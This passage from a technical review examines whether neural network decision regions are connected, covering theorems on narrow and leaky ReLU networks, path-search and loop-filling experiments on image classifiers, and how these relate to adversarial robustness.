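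However, later theoretical work found that training can push weights towards low rank without reaching it. The usual measure of this is stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is close to 1 when one direction dominates, even if the matrix has full rank. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, proved that on nearly orthogonal training data, gradient descent drives the stable rank of a leaky ReLU network to 1. For ReLU, they proved only that the stable rank stays below a constant.

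The matrix in the band example has full rank and a stable rank of 1.000025. When the second entry in each row has size a, the stable rank is 1 + a² and the join is at 0.05/a, so the join moves to infinity as the stable rank approaches 1. In this example, a trained network could satisfy the full-rank condition at every step while its join moved farther out than any relevant input.

The bias towards low rank depends on the activation function and the loss. In deep networks without activation functions, training with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or exponential loss on separable data leads to rank-one weights. *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* (Thien Le and Jegelka, 2022) extends this result to the last few linear layers of ReLU networks, but shows that it fails in general for complete ReLU layers. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*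 (2022) reports that training with square loss, the squared difference between output and target, has no bias towards minimal rank, at least in two-layer ReLU networks on small data sets.

### What training does when the network is wide enough

When a network is wider than its input, the theorems no longer guarantee that decision regions are connected, so any connection has to come from training. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) proves that this happens in one setting. When a two-layer leaky ReLU network is trained on high-dimensional data by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, its decision boundary becomes linear, so both regions are connected. The proof depends on the leaky slope, not a narrow layer, and the paper conjectures that the linear boundary may not carry over to plain ReLU.

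For ReLU networks, the evidence is experimental. Salman, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks*, trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, once with the correct labels and once with random ones, until the training error was close to zero. They measured how far the predicted label stayed the same along the line through two training images that shared a label. The distances were almost the same for correct and random labels, and the networks mostly kept the label all the way from one image to the other. The same was true on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

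This is striking because two digits that share a random label have nothing else in common, so nothing about the images justifies giving that label to the points between them. A straight path is also more than connectedness requires, since any path within the region would do.

The joins were thinner with random labels. Salman and colleagues also followed lines through the midpoints of triangles formed by three images with the same label, and the network's label changed after a much shorter distance with random labels than with correct ones. Shrinking the digits to 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 pixels shortened these distances for random labels but hardly changed them for correct ones. Their main network had three layers of 128 units, fewer than the 196 inputs of the 14 by 14 images, so the shorter distances for those images can't be the result of a network wider than its input.

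One plausible explanation is that high-dimensional training images are so far apart that a nearly linear boundary can fit almost any labels. If the boundary were linear, the label would stay the same along the straight line between any two points of the same class. With fewer dimensions, the network has to bend its boundary more to fit random labels, and lines joining points of one class cross or pass close to lines joining points of another. Nobody has proved this explanation for deep ReLU networks.

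More recent work shows that training settings affect how fragmented the regions look. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew straight lines between random pairs of training images and counted the stretches with a constant predicted label. Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave fewer stretches across several architectures on CIFAR-10. Mixup also lowered the count for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Mixup trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, so it changes the regions directly by adding a loss between the training points.

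For ResNet-18, the average number of stretches per line was 1.13 before training, 3.14 after 20 passes through the data and 3.26 after 200. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about 90% of random pairs have different labels and need at least two stretches. A network that classifies the training images correctly therefore averages at least 1.9. The trained network averages little more than one stretch above that minimum. The untrained network scores lower only because it gives almost every input the same label, so training divides what is close to a single region rather than joining scattered pieces.

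A count along a line can't determine the number of components. The experiments varied the optimiser's settings but not the loss, so they also don't show whether cross-entropy produces more connected regions than another loss would.

Li and colleagues support the effect of the learning rate with a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks, trained by gradient descent on square loss with fixed output weights. The argument has three steps:

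1. Each extra change of label along a line requires another hidden unit to switch on or off, so the number of active units at the two ends limits the number of stretches.
2. Active units make the loss surface more sharply curved.
3. Gradient descent with learning rate η tends to settle where the curvature is around 2/η, so a larger learning rate leaves room for fewer active units.

The paper proves the first two steps and assumes the third, a well-known observation called the edge of stability. The resulting limit on the average number of stretches is proportional to N/(r²η), where N is the number of training examples, r is a lower bound on their length as vectors, and η is the learning rate. The limit falls as the learning rate rises but grows with the training set, so it explains a trend rather than the small counts measured on CIFAR-10.

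Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) report similar evidence in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They found it much easier to fill loops within a single region in trained networks than in adjusted random ones, but caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Adversarial training changes the loss more directly, by training the network on the worst input found within a small distance of each example. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial training moved boundaries further from CIFAR-10 images and made them flatter, and that the training method had a much stronger effect than the architecture. The paper measured distance and curvature but not whether regions were connected. Adversarial training penalises a join only where it comes within the chosen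 distance of a training example, so in the band example, a distance of 1 would leave the join at x_2 = 10 untouched.

### Why a wider network may be no more robust

Quynh Nguyen and colleagues recommend wide layers partly as protection against adversarial examples, but this protection depends on training finding a network that is hard to attack. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting where such a network exists but gradient flow leads to one that is easier to attack.

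The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions. The centres all lie at distance √d from the origin, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. Each cluster is a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate, and all its points have the same label, +1 or −1. The clusters are far enough apart that a classifier could place its boundary well away from all of them.

A two-layer ReLU network with one unit per cluster does this. The unit for a cluster with centre μ has weights 4μ/d and bias −2. Its input is 4 − 2 = 2 at its own centre and close to −2 at the other centres, so normally only one unit is active. Frei and colleagues proved that this network classifies almost every point correctly, and that changing its answer requires a perturbation longer than √d/8.

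Gradient flow with logistic or exponential loss does not lead to the robust network. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss falls below 1/n, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the training set, every such stationary point classifies new examples well but is easy to attack. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) flips the answer on nearly every input. With about √d clusters, this length grows only as d^(1/4), while the robust network withstands perturbations whose length grows as √d.

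We can see why from a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. The score at each centre is then close to +1 or −1. A perturbation that combines small steps against all k centres changes the score a little through each one, so a length of about √(d/k) is enough to cancel the score. In the robust network, a perturbation near a centre affects only the one active unit, so the other k − 1 directions contribute nothing. The trained networks aren't linear, but the proof shows that they are sensitive to all k directions in the same way. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on every input and on every network that gradient flow can reach.

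The theorem holds for any number of hidden units, so for data like these, adding units doesn't make the trained network robust, even though a robust network with only k units exists. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with gradient flow, so it doesn't establish the same result for deep image classifiers, but it does show that width alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

Frei and colleagues don't discuss whether decision regions are connected, but an earlier theorem by Trung Le and Phung, for a single narrow ReLU layer, implies that both regions of the robust network are connected. The theorem applies because the network needs only k hidden units, k is well below d under Frei and colleagues' assumptions, and the nearly orthogonal centres give the weight matrix full rank. The network that is hardest to attack in this setting therefore has connected regions, so robustness doesn't require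 separate regions.

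## Testing whether a trained network's regions are connected

The theorems on narrow networks do not cover large image classifiers such as ResNet-50, so researchers have to test whether these classifiers' decision regions are connected by running the network on many inputs. Each run gives the label of only one point, but connectedness depends on the labels of infinitely many points.

A successful test is also more conclusive than a failed one. If the label stays the same along an entire path between two images, both images lie in the same component. A search that finds no path may have missed one. Proving that a region is disconnected requires a barrier that every path must cross, like the line x_2 = 2 in the ReLU counterexample. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, such a barrier has 150,527 dimensions, so checking all of it is far harder than checking a path.

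### Searching for a path between two images

The standard search comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. It takes two inputs with the same predicted label and builds a path out of straight segments:

1. Try the straight line between the two inputs, running the network on closely spaced points along it.
2. If some point has another label, take the midpoint of the line. If the midpoint itself has the wrong label, add the smallest change that gives it the right one.
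3. Repeat the procedure on the two segments that meet at the new midpoint, until every sampled point on the whole path has the right label.

The distance between neighbouring samples was about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original inputs, so checking one straight line takes around 10,000 runs of the network.

Fawzi and co-authors applied the search to CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. They tested three kinds of endpoint pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. In the first, both endpoints were images from the validation set, which the network had not seen in training. In the second, one endpoint was an image of something else, adversarially perturbed to move it into the same class as the first image. In the third, one endpoint was random noise perturbed in the same way. The search found a path for all 3,000 pairs. Fawzi and co-authors also report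 similar results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, but give no figures.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the paper, concluded that a path always exists. The 2018 version says only that the evidence hints at this, and adds that sampling does not formally certify a path, because another class could occupy the gap between two samples.

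The paths were almost straight. They had about ten intermediate points and were on average only 0.01% longer than the straight line. By Pythagoras' theorem, a path that much longer can't stray from the line by more than about 0.7% of the distance between its ends. The detours were still necessary. In one example, the straight line between two photographs crossed the regions of four other classes, while the bent path stayed in one region.

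The regions are therefore not convex, and a second experiment measured how far from convex they are. Fawzi and colleagues blended random images from the same region, using positive weights that add up to one. In a convex region, every such mixture keeps the label. For ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, about 80% of two-image mixtures kept it, but in the 2017 version, mixtures of five or more images usually lost it. Each two-image mixture is a single point on the line between two images, so if about a fifth of these points have a different label, at least about a fifth of the lines leave the region somewhere, and probably more.

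Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, used a different method to search for paths. They placed a chain of points on the straight line between each pair and moved them all at once to lower the loss, with a spring-like force to keep them evenly spaced. On a ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10, the straight line was enough for 19 of 25 pairs, and the other six needed a bent path.

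They also searched for paths between the outputs of hidden layers. In the last hidden layer, a straight line was enough for all 25 pairs, but this was guaranteed if the network classified the images correctly, because each class's winning set in that layer is convex, as in the proof of Theorem 3.10. We also can't infer from paths in a hidden layer whether the region in input space is connected, because the points between two hidden outputs may not be the output of any image.

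### What the successful searches can rule out

A pair of images fails when the two images lie in different components. If 1,000 random pairs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would fail. If one component holds almost all of a class's images, a failure rate of 0.3% means that about 0.15% of the images lie outside it. If we test only 25 pairs and none fail, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

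These figures are averages over all classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 1,000 pairs come to about one per class. If one class had two components of equal size, both points of a random pair from that class would fall in the same component half the time, and the test would not detect the split.

Swaminathan and Akgün provide better evidence about individual classes, although their main purpose was to study loops. For each of six ImageNet networks and each of the 1,000 labels, they took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a ring, using the search by Fawzi's group for each side. This makes 24,000 paths. Suppose a class had a second component containing 10% of its images. Four random images would then all lie in one component with a probability of about 66%, so a split in one class could easily go unnoticed. But if ten classes had such a split, the chance of missing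 all ten in a given network would be below 2%. (Swaminathan and Akgün took the first four suitable images for each label instead of a random draw, so this is only an approximation.)

Four of the six networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU: EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. If their regions are connected too, the tendency that Minh Le attributed to ReLU networks is not specific to ReLU.

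### When the search misses a path that exists

The earlier example of two blue blocks separated by a red band shows how a search can fail. The narrow leaky ReLU network for that example has a connected blue region, but the region's two pieces join only above x_2 = 10. We can run the search by hand from (−1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0).

The midpoint, (0, 0), is red. The nearest blue points lie at x_1 = ±1.01, so the smallest change moves the midpoint sideways to the edge of one block, not up to the join. After one more repair, the search has a point on the edge of each block and still has to cross the band. The next midpoint is again near x_1 = 0, and its repair again moves it sideways.

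The edges of the blocks tilt slightly, so each repair also lifts the point, by an average of about 0.004 per round. The search would reach the join after about 2,500 rounds. Someone who stopped it after 100 rounds would conclude that the region is disconnected, although Theorem 3.10 proves that it is connected. If we shrink the tilt as described earlier, without moving the join, the number of rounds grows without limit.

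The published algorithm has no stopping rule, so in practice the tester has to set a limit and should record any search that reaches it as unresolved.

The successes on real networks are informative because the search can only find joins close to the straight line, and it found one for every pair. In CaffeNet, typical detours stayed within 1% of the distance between the endpoints, whereas the join in the band example is more than three times that distance from the line.

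This may be partly because each repair is a targeted adversarial attack, since it looks for the smallest change that gives an input a chosen label. In a network that is easy to attack, almost any point on the line is close to a point with the right label. A path then exists if the small change can vary continuously along the line. The sensitivity that produces adversarial examples may therefore also make these paths easy to find. Adversarially trained networks would be a useful comparison.

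### Paths along which the network stays confident

A path within a decision region may pass through inputs where the winning class barely leads. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) more strictly require the cross-entropy loss for the class to stay below 0.001 along the whole path, so the network gives the class a probability above 99.9% at every point. All inputs that meet this condition are in the decision region, so a low-loss path also shows that its endpoints lie in one component. The reverse doesn't hold, because a connected region may contain several separate areas of high confidence.

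The method takes its name from research on weights, where "mode connectivity" means that low-loss paths join different solutions that training can reach. Vrabel's group kept the weights fixed and varied the input instead. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, they chose pairs of validation images with a loss of around 0.0001 or lower, and ran the network on 1,000 points along the line between each pair. They then adjusted the point with the highest loss by gradient descent to lower its loss.

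To keep this change simple, the researchers let the point move only at right angles to the original line and added penalties to the loss for moving far and for adding fine-grained noise. For two pictures of jackfruit, the largest change to any pixel was between 1% and 5% of the largest pixel value, and the loss stayed below 0.001 along two straight segments through the adjusted point. When a segment still had a peak above the threshold, they repeated the procedure on it. They found a low-loss path for every pair they tried, and got similar results with a vision transformer and with several networks trained on CIFAR-10.

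Adversarial examples were harder to connect. The group perturbed a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, then joined it to a real image of a golf ball by a path that needed more than one adjusted point. They also compared the straight lines joining two real images with those joining a real image and an adversarial example, using 5,000 pairs of each kind. The median peak loss along the line was 1.79 for real pairs and 5.99 for mixed pairs, equivalent to probabilities of about 17% and 0.25% for the class. With 1,000 classes, 17% can still be the highest probability, so a peak in the loss doesn't necessarily mean that the line leaves the region.

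This is consistent with the finding by Fawzi's group that paths to adversarial examples are nearly straight, because a path may need only a tiny detour to avoid a high peak on the straight line.

Vrabel and co-authors used the difference in peaks to detect adversarial examples. For each input, their detector records how the loss varies along the line to a reference image of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it was 93.7% accurate for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation, but only 69.8% accurate for the simpler fast gradient sign method. They did not test the detector against attackers who know about it and try to evade it.

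### Connection in networks without training

If a network's regions are connected before training, training can't have created the connection, so Vrabel and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with random weights. Because a random network isn't confident about real photographs, the researchers started from noise and optimised two different inputs until the loss for a chosen class fell below 0.0005. After two rounds of adjustment, a path of four straight segments joined the two inputs, with the loss below 0.001 throughout. The same test on an untrained GoogLeNet failed at the first step because the optimisation never reached inputs with a low enough loss.

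One proposed explanation comes from percolation theory, which studies grids whose cells are filled at random with probability p. If p is low, the filled cells form small clusters. Above a critical value of p, one cluster stretches across the whole grid. The critical value is about 0.59 on a two-dimensional square grid and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because each cell has more neighbours in higher dimensions.

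To apply this to a network, they divide the input space into tiny cubes and label each cube by the network's approximate output there. If the labels were independent and the space had enough dimensions, even a rare label's frequency would exceed the critical value, and almost all inputs with similar outputs would belong to one cluster.

Vrabel and colleagues present this as a conjecture and only sketch a proof, because a network's outputs on nearby inputs aren't independent. They expect the positive correlation between neighbours to make connection more likely, but positive correlation isn't enough by itself. If a network's output depends only on x_1, neighbouring cubes almost always have the same label, but the region where |x_1| > 1 still has two components in any number of dimensions. A proof would have to show that random weights rarely produce disconnected regions like this one.

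Training seems to change how easy the paths are to find. The group followed a ResNet-18 through training, using five pairs of optimised inputs per class. The average peak along the straight line between paired inputs fell early on and then levelled off, while the peaks began to vary more between pairs.

### Filling loops

Two images can lie in the same component even if the region has a hole. To look for holes, Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether they could fill a loop with a surface that stays inside the region. If such a surface exists, the loop can shrink to a point along it, as every loop in a simply connected region can.

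With d inputs, the test can detect a hole that extends through d − 2 dimensions, because a loop around it can't shrink to a point without crossing the hole. In three dimensions, an infinitely long pole is such a hole. The test can't detect an isolated pocket of another class, because the surface that fills the loop can bulge around the pocket, as it could around a ball in three dimensions.

Each loop consisted of four paths joining four images with the same predicted label. Swaminathan and Akgün kept these paths fixed and filled the interior with a patch that blends smoothly between the four corner images. They ran the network on a grid of points in the patch. If any point had the wrong label, they divided the patch into four smaller ones and used small targeted changes to repair any new interior corner with the wrong label. They then repeated the check on each smaller patch.

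A patch passed if every grid point had the right label, or if all four corners had the right label and lay no further apart than a threshold τ. Distance was the root mean square difference over the pixels, and τ was half of one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A loop counted as filled if every patch passed within 14 rounds of division, and as unresolved otherwise.

They filled all 6,000 ImageNet loops, one per label for each of the six networks, and none needed more than ten rounds. The average number of patches per loop ranged from 4,462 for Swin-T to 24,248 for DenseNet-121. They had to complete 61 loops after the first run, 37 with replacement images because an original image was not valid and 24 because the output was missing, but neither problem was a failure to fill a loop.

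For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network twice, from different random starting points, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They also tested two networks with random weights. One gave the same label to all 10,000 test images, which left no other regions to study, so the researchers subtracted each class's average score before choosing the label. This spread the predictions over more classes.

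| CIFAR-100 network | Loops filled | Median number of patches | Right label on the first patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first start | 1,000 of 1,000 | 7,960 | 84% |
| Trained, second start | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8,482 | 81% |
| Adjusted random, first start | 394 of 770 | 64,564 | 6% |
| Adjusted random, second start | 483 of 750 | 60,690 | 7% |

They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted random ones. The other 643 loops were unresolved and may still have fillings. The search had already joined the corners of these loops with paths, so images were connected in both kinds of network, but loops were harder to fill in the random ones.

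The adjustment also changes the regions, so training isn't the only difference between the two groups. Snapshots taken during training are also inconclusive, because the number of patches showed no steady trend between the first pass through the data, when accuracy was about 25%, and the thirtieth, when it was about 68%.

### Testing the loop test on a known hole

To check that the procedure doesn't simply fill every loop, Swaminathan and Akgün tested it on an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a flat ring in two of the 3,072 input coordinates, and the other coordinates could take any value. A loop around the ring can't be filled, and the procedure correctly left it unresolved when the hole's radius was τ, 2τ, 8τ or 24τ. When the radius was τ/2 or less, the procedure missed the hole and wrongly accepted a filling.

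This control also showed why the acceptance rule matters, since counting every returned surface as a filling would have hidden a failure. With the largest hole, the software returned a surface and marked the run as successful, although 14,732 patches had met neither condition by the last round.

The threshold τ may be coarse compared with the detail of real decision boundaries. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün reconstructed, the largest movement they measured from a repair was about a tenth of τ. Labels can therefore change over distances much smaller than τ, but the procedure never checks the inside of a patch that it accepts because of its size. When they sampled two of the Swin-T surfaces more densely, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label, and all six exceptions lay inside such patches.

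A smaller threshold would catch more of these errors but require more patches. For a set of 112 loops that could be filled at every threshold tested, reducing τ from one grey level to an eighth of one increased the average number of patches about 36-fold.

### Why a slice can look fragmented

Another common way to examine decision regions is to take a plane through the input space, usually one containing three images, and colour each point by its predicted label. Somepalli and colleagues (2022) measured fragmentation by counting the separate pieces of the class regions in such planes. The line counts by Li and colleagues are a one-dimensional version of this method.

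Pieces that are separate in the slice may join outside it. A cut across both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate discs, although the horseshoe was in one piece. Suppose a network with three inputs predicts class 1 wherever |x_1| > 1 or x_3 > 1. In the slice where x_3 = 0, class 1 occupies two half-planes with a band of another class between them. In the full space, a path can stay in class 1 by rising above x_3 = 1, crossing over the band and coming down on the other side.

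A two-dimensional slice of ImageNet's input space leaves out 150,526 of its 150,528 dimensions, so regions that look separate in the slice could be connected in many directions outside it. Fawzi and colleagues plotted a slice containing the straight line between two validation images, and several other regions cut across the line. They then plotted a narrow slice along each segment of the bent path between the images. In these slices, the path stayed inside one region. The supplementary material to *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* has similar plots for paths to adversarial examples and to perturbed noise. The detours were tiny, but they left the original plane, so a plot of that plane couldn't show them.

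A slice in which two points are connected is much stronger evidence than one in which they are separated, since any path within the slice is also a path in the full space. A slice can show more pieces than the region has components, as with the horseshoe, or fewer, because a plane misses most components of a badly fragmented region. Slices are still useful for comparing two networks by how often the label changes near the same images.

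### Persistent homology

Persistent homology estimates the shape of a set from a sample of its points. It places a ball of radius r around each point and increases r from zero. At first no balls touch and every point is a separate piece, but pieces merge as the balls grow and overlap. The method records the range of r over which each piece, loop or higher-dimensional hole exists. Features that last over a long range probably belong to the set, while those with a short range are more likely to come from gaps in the sample.

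Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2019) is the main reference for applying the method to classifiers. According to Swaminathan and Akgün, the three researchers used labelled points to infer the shape of decision boundaries and to help choose between models.

Connectedness is difficult to test this way because the estimate depends on where the sample comes from. In the band example, suppose we apply the method to many blue points from the data. The two blocks are 2 units apart, so the balls around their points first meet at r = 1, and the method finds two pieces from a very small radius up to 1. The sample has no points near x_2 = 10, where the network might join the blocks. The method therefore finds two pieces whether or not the network joins them, and its result describes the data rather than the network's decision region.

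We could instead sample points from the whole input space and run the network on each one to get its label. This works well in two dimensions, but a grid with ten points along each side of a d-dimensional cube has 10^d points, which is 10^784 for MNIST. A path search needs far fewer runs because it checks only the points along one route.

### Checking the gaps between samples

All the path tests check a finite number of points, so a thin strip of another class could lie between two neighbouring samples. A limit on how quickly the scores change can rule this out. Suppose the difference between the winning score and any other score changes by at most K per unit of distance, and neighbouring samples are a distance s apart. Every point between two samples is within s/2 of one of them, so if the winning class leads by more than Ks/2 at every sample, no other class can score higher anywhere between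 them. The known limits for deep networks are often so loose that s would have to be extremely small.

For a ReLU network, one can check exactly whether the label stays the same along a straight segment. The scores along the segment are linear except where some unit switches on or off, and one can compute these switching points. Between neighbouring switching points, the winning class's lead over any other class is also linear, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. Apart from rounding errors, it is therefore enough to check the label at the switching points and the segment's two endpoints. The check also works with max-pooling if one includes the points where the largest value changes, but it doesn't work for transformers, whose scores are not piecewise linear.

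### Staying within the range of valid images

A path can also leave the range of valid pixel values. A straight line between two valid images stays within the range because a blend of two grey values lies between them, but Swaminathan and Akgün note that their repaired inputs need not. This can matter because a region may be connected in the whole space but disconnected inside a box, as an example from Beise and colleagues shows. A tester who cares about valid images should restrict each repair to the allowed range and then check the label again.

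Most image files store only whole grey levels, so a repair much smaller than one grey level may disappear when the image is saved. Swaminathan and Akgün checked that their four starting images kept their labels after saving and reloading, but they didn't require this of the points on the surfaces. A path can therefore exist in the continuous input space even if many of its points would be labelled differently once saved as ordinary image files.

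Vrabel and colleagues note in the 2024 preprint of their paper that their method needs continuous inputs and would have to be changed for language models, which read text as a sequence of separate tokens.

### Choosing the endpoints

A path test cannot find a component that contains neither endpoint of the path. Most endpoints in these experiments were photographs, and some selections favoured easy cases. For their demonstrations, Vrabel and colleagues chose images with a very low loss. For the comparison of 5,000 pairs, they started with seven pairs per class and dropped the two with the largest difference in loss between their endpoints. In both cases, they left out images on which the network was uncertain, and these may be the most likely to lie in a separate component.

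The perturbed endpoints in the experiment by Fawzi's group cover more of the space, but they are also biased towards large components. An attack that follows the gradient of a score tends to enter the part of a region that affects the scores over a wide area. A small detached pocket may have no effect on the gradient at the starting image, so the attack can miss it. To look for pockets, one could sample many random points close to an image, keep those whose label differs from the image's, and try to connect each to an ordinary member of its predicted class.

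Gu and Borovykh suggest also using misclassified images as endpoints. These could plausibly lie in separate components, because the network has put them in a class whose other members look different. If a network labels a photograph of a wolf as a dog, there may be a small, separate dog region around that photograph, or the main dog region may extend that far. A path search can confirm the second possibility, but if it fails, both remain open.

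## Testing whether the connection causes wrong predictions

A path search can show that a mislabelled image lies in the same component as ordinary members of its predicted class, but not that this connection causes the error. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* reports the first experiment to link connection and error. The experiment recreates the band example with images, with one class at both ends of a line and the other in the middle.

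### One digit at different angles

Quynh Nguyen and colleagues made a data set by rotating a single MNIST image of the digit 1. The red class had angles between −5 and 5 degrees, and the blue class had angles from −20 to −15 and from 15 to 20 degrees. Each class had 2,000 training images. Since only the angle varies, the ideal classifier assigns two separate ranges of angles to the blue class.

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units, as many as there are pixels. It made no errors on the training images and its weight matrices had full rank, so Theorem 3.10 applies and the blue region must be connected.

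To find a path, they chose one blue image from each range of angles. They also altered a red image with a one-step targeted attack, which uses the gradient to shift every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction should make the chosen class more likely. The altered digit still looked red, but the network labelled it blue. They drew a straight line from the first blue image to the altered red one, and another from there to the second blue image. They divided each line into 10,000 equal steps, and the network labelled the image at every step blue with high confidence. Many of these images looked like red digits.

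A repeat of the experiment on ordinary MNIST, with all ten classes, used a network with 200 leaky ReLU units, again trained until it made no errors. The path ran between two different-looking 5s through an altered 4, and the network confidently labelled every image on it as a 5.

The group saw this as support for their warning that an attacker could use such paths against narrow networks. They also argued that only a classifier rich enough to represent the true boundaries can avoid such paths, so they rejected the idea that a simpler classifier is safer.

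### What the path adds to the theorem

The researchers made the altered red image first and looked for a path afterwards. Once the network had labelled that image blue, the theorem guaranteed a path from it to every other image labelled blue, because there is only one blue component. The experiment showed that two straight segments are enough for a path and that the network's confidence stays high along them, but it didn't show that the connection caused the error.

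The theorem doesn't require the path to pass near a red digit, since a blue path can go around the short curve of red digits at a distance. This path came close to a red digit because the researchers chose an altered red digit as its midpoint.

They don't report whether the direct line between the two blue images also stays blue. The midpoint of that line is a blend of a digit leaning left and one leaning right, which looks like a faint cross and belongs to neither class. If the network labels the whole line blue, it connects the two ranges of angles without mislabelling any red digit.

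### An error without connection, and connection without errors

Two small examples show that connection is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. For the first, suppose that cat photographs are points in the plane with x_1 ≤ 0, one of them at the origin, and that dog photographs have x_1 ≥ 10. A ReLU network can compute

f_dog − f_cat = max(x_1 − 5, 0) + max(0.02 − |x_1 − 0.02| − |x_2|, 0) − 0.01,

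since |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0). The first term creates the main dog region, to the right of x_1 = 5.01. The second adds a tiny diamond-shaped island of dog centred at (0.02, 0). The network labels every photograph correctly, but moving the cat at the origin by slightly more than 0.01 turns it into a dog, although the dog region is disconnected.

Suppose we join the island to the main region by a strip 0.002 wide along the x_1 axis. The dog region becomes connected, but the strip lies behind the island, so no cat photograph is any closer to the dog region than before. The adversarial example is therefore the same with or without the strip.

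This network has two inputs and five units in its first hidden layer. Beise and colleagues proved that if no layer is wider than the input, all components of the network's decision regions are unbounded, so it can't have a closed island. Widening a network beyond its input dimension, as Quynh Nguyen's group recommends, therefore makes closed islands of wrong predictions possible.

For the second example, take the band data but leave a gap between the classes, like the gap in the angles of the rotated digits. Red points have x_1 between −1 and 1, blue points have x_1 between −4 and −3 or between 3 and 4, and x_2 stays between −0.5 and 0.5. A leaky ReLU network with slope 0.1 has the two hidden units

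σ(x_1 + 0.005x_2 − 2) and σ(−x_1 + 0.005x_2 − 2).

The blue score is their sum and the red score is −0.39. The weight matrix has full rank, so the blue region must be connected, and its two pieces join above x_2 = 10. Near the data, the boundaries lie at about x_1 = ±2.01. A data point must move by at least 0.986 before its label changes. No classifier can raise this minimum above 1, because the nearest red and blue points are 2 apart. The network is therefore almost as robust as possible, even though its blue region is connected.

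If we replace both values of 0.005 with zero, the weight matrix no longer has full rank and an endless red band separates the two blue pieces. The smallest input change that alters a label rises from 0.986 to 0.989. Only the original network has a connected blue region, but the two networks are otherwise almost identical and their robustness is practically the same.

The same construction works for the rotated digits if projecting them onto some direction in pixel space orders them by angle. Two hidden units are enough, and the other 782 can have output weights of zero. The blue region would be connected, as the theorem requires, and its boundaries would lie in the gaps between the classes. The error that the researchers found therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

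### Whether real adversarial examples lie on islands

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy small, improbable pockets, but later measurements found much larger areas. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added random noise to 125 adversarial images. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to escape the adversarial area completely.

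Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. They also tried random directions between these, and where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, it was usually not much further away. They concluded that the boundary stays close to an image across a large continuous subspace, which contradicts the idea of isolated pockets.

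These measurements don't show whether an area connects to the rest of its class, because even a large area can be isolated. Fawzi's group tested this more directly by searching for paths between images, and found paths from adversarially perturbed images to real ones as reliably as between pairs of real photographs. If correctly and incorrectly classified inputs are equally connected, connection doesn't explain which ones the network gets wrong.

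### The missing comparison with wider networks

Quynh Nguyen's group did not report the same attack on networks with more than 784 hidden units. A control would keep the rotated digits, training procedure and attack the same and vary the width, for example from 392 to 3,136 units, with several training runs at each width. For every network, the tester would record the smallest change that makes the network classify a red digit as blue, and whether a path search can join the two groups of blue digits. If connection causes the errors, this change should be larger for networks with separate blue regions than for connected networks of the same width.

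Even if narrower networks made more errors, that wouldn't show that the connection was the cause, because width has other effects. A layer with fewer units than inputs ignores the input directions in its kernel. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) uses this to prove a limit on narrow random networks. If an ignored direction lies in a certain cone, there is an input x in one class, with −x in the other, for which the first layer gives the same output as for −x. The later layers then can't distinguish the two inputs, so the network must get at least one of them wrong. A narrow layer can thus cause errors directly, as well as forcing the decision regions of a leaky ReLU network to be connected.

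The blue region may also stay connected at every width, because training often joins regions that the architecture would allow to be separate. The experiment would then have no disconnected networks to compare with the connected ones. One solution is to force the first weight matrix to have rank one, as in the band example, so that an endless red band can separate the two blue groups.

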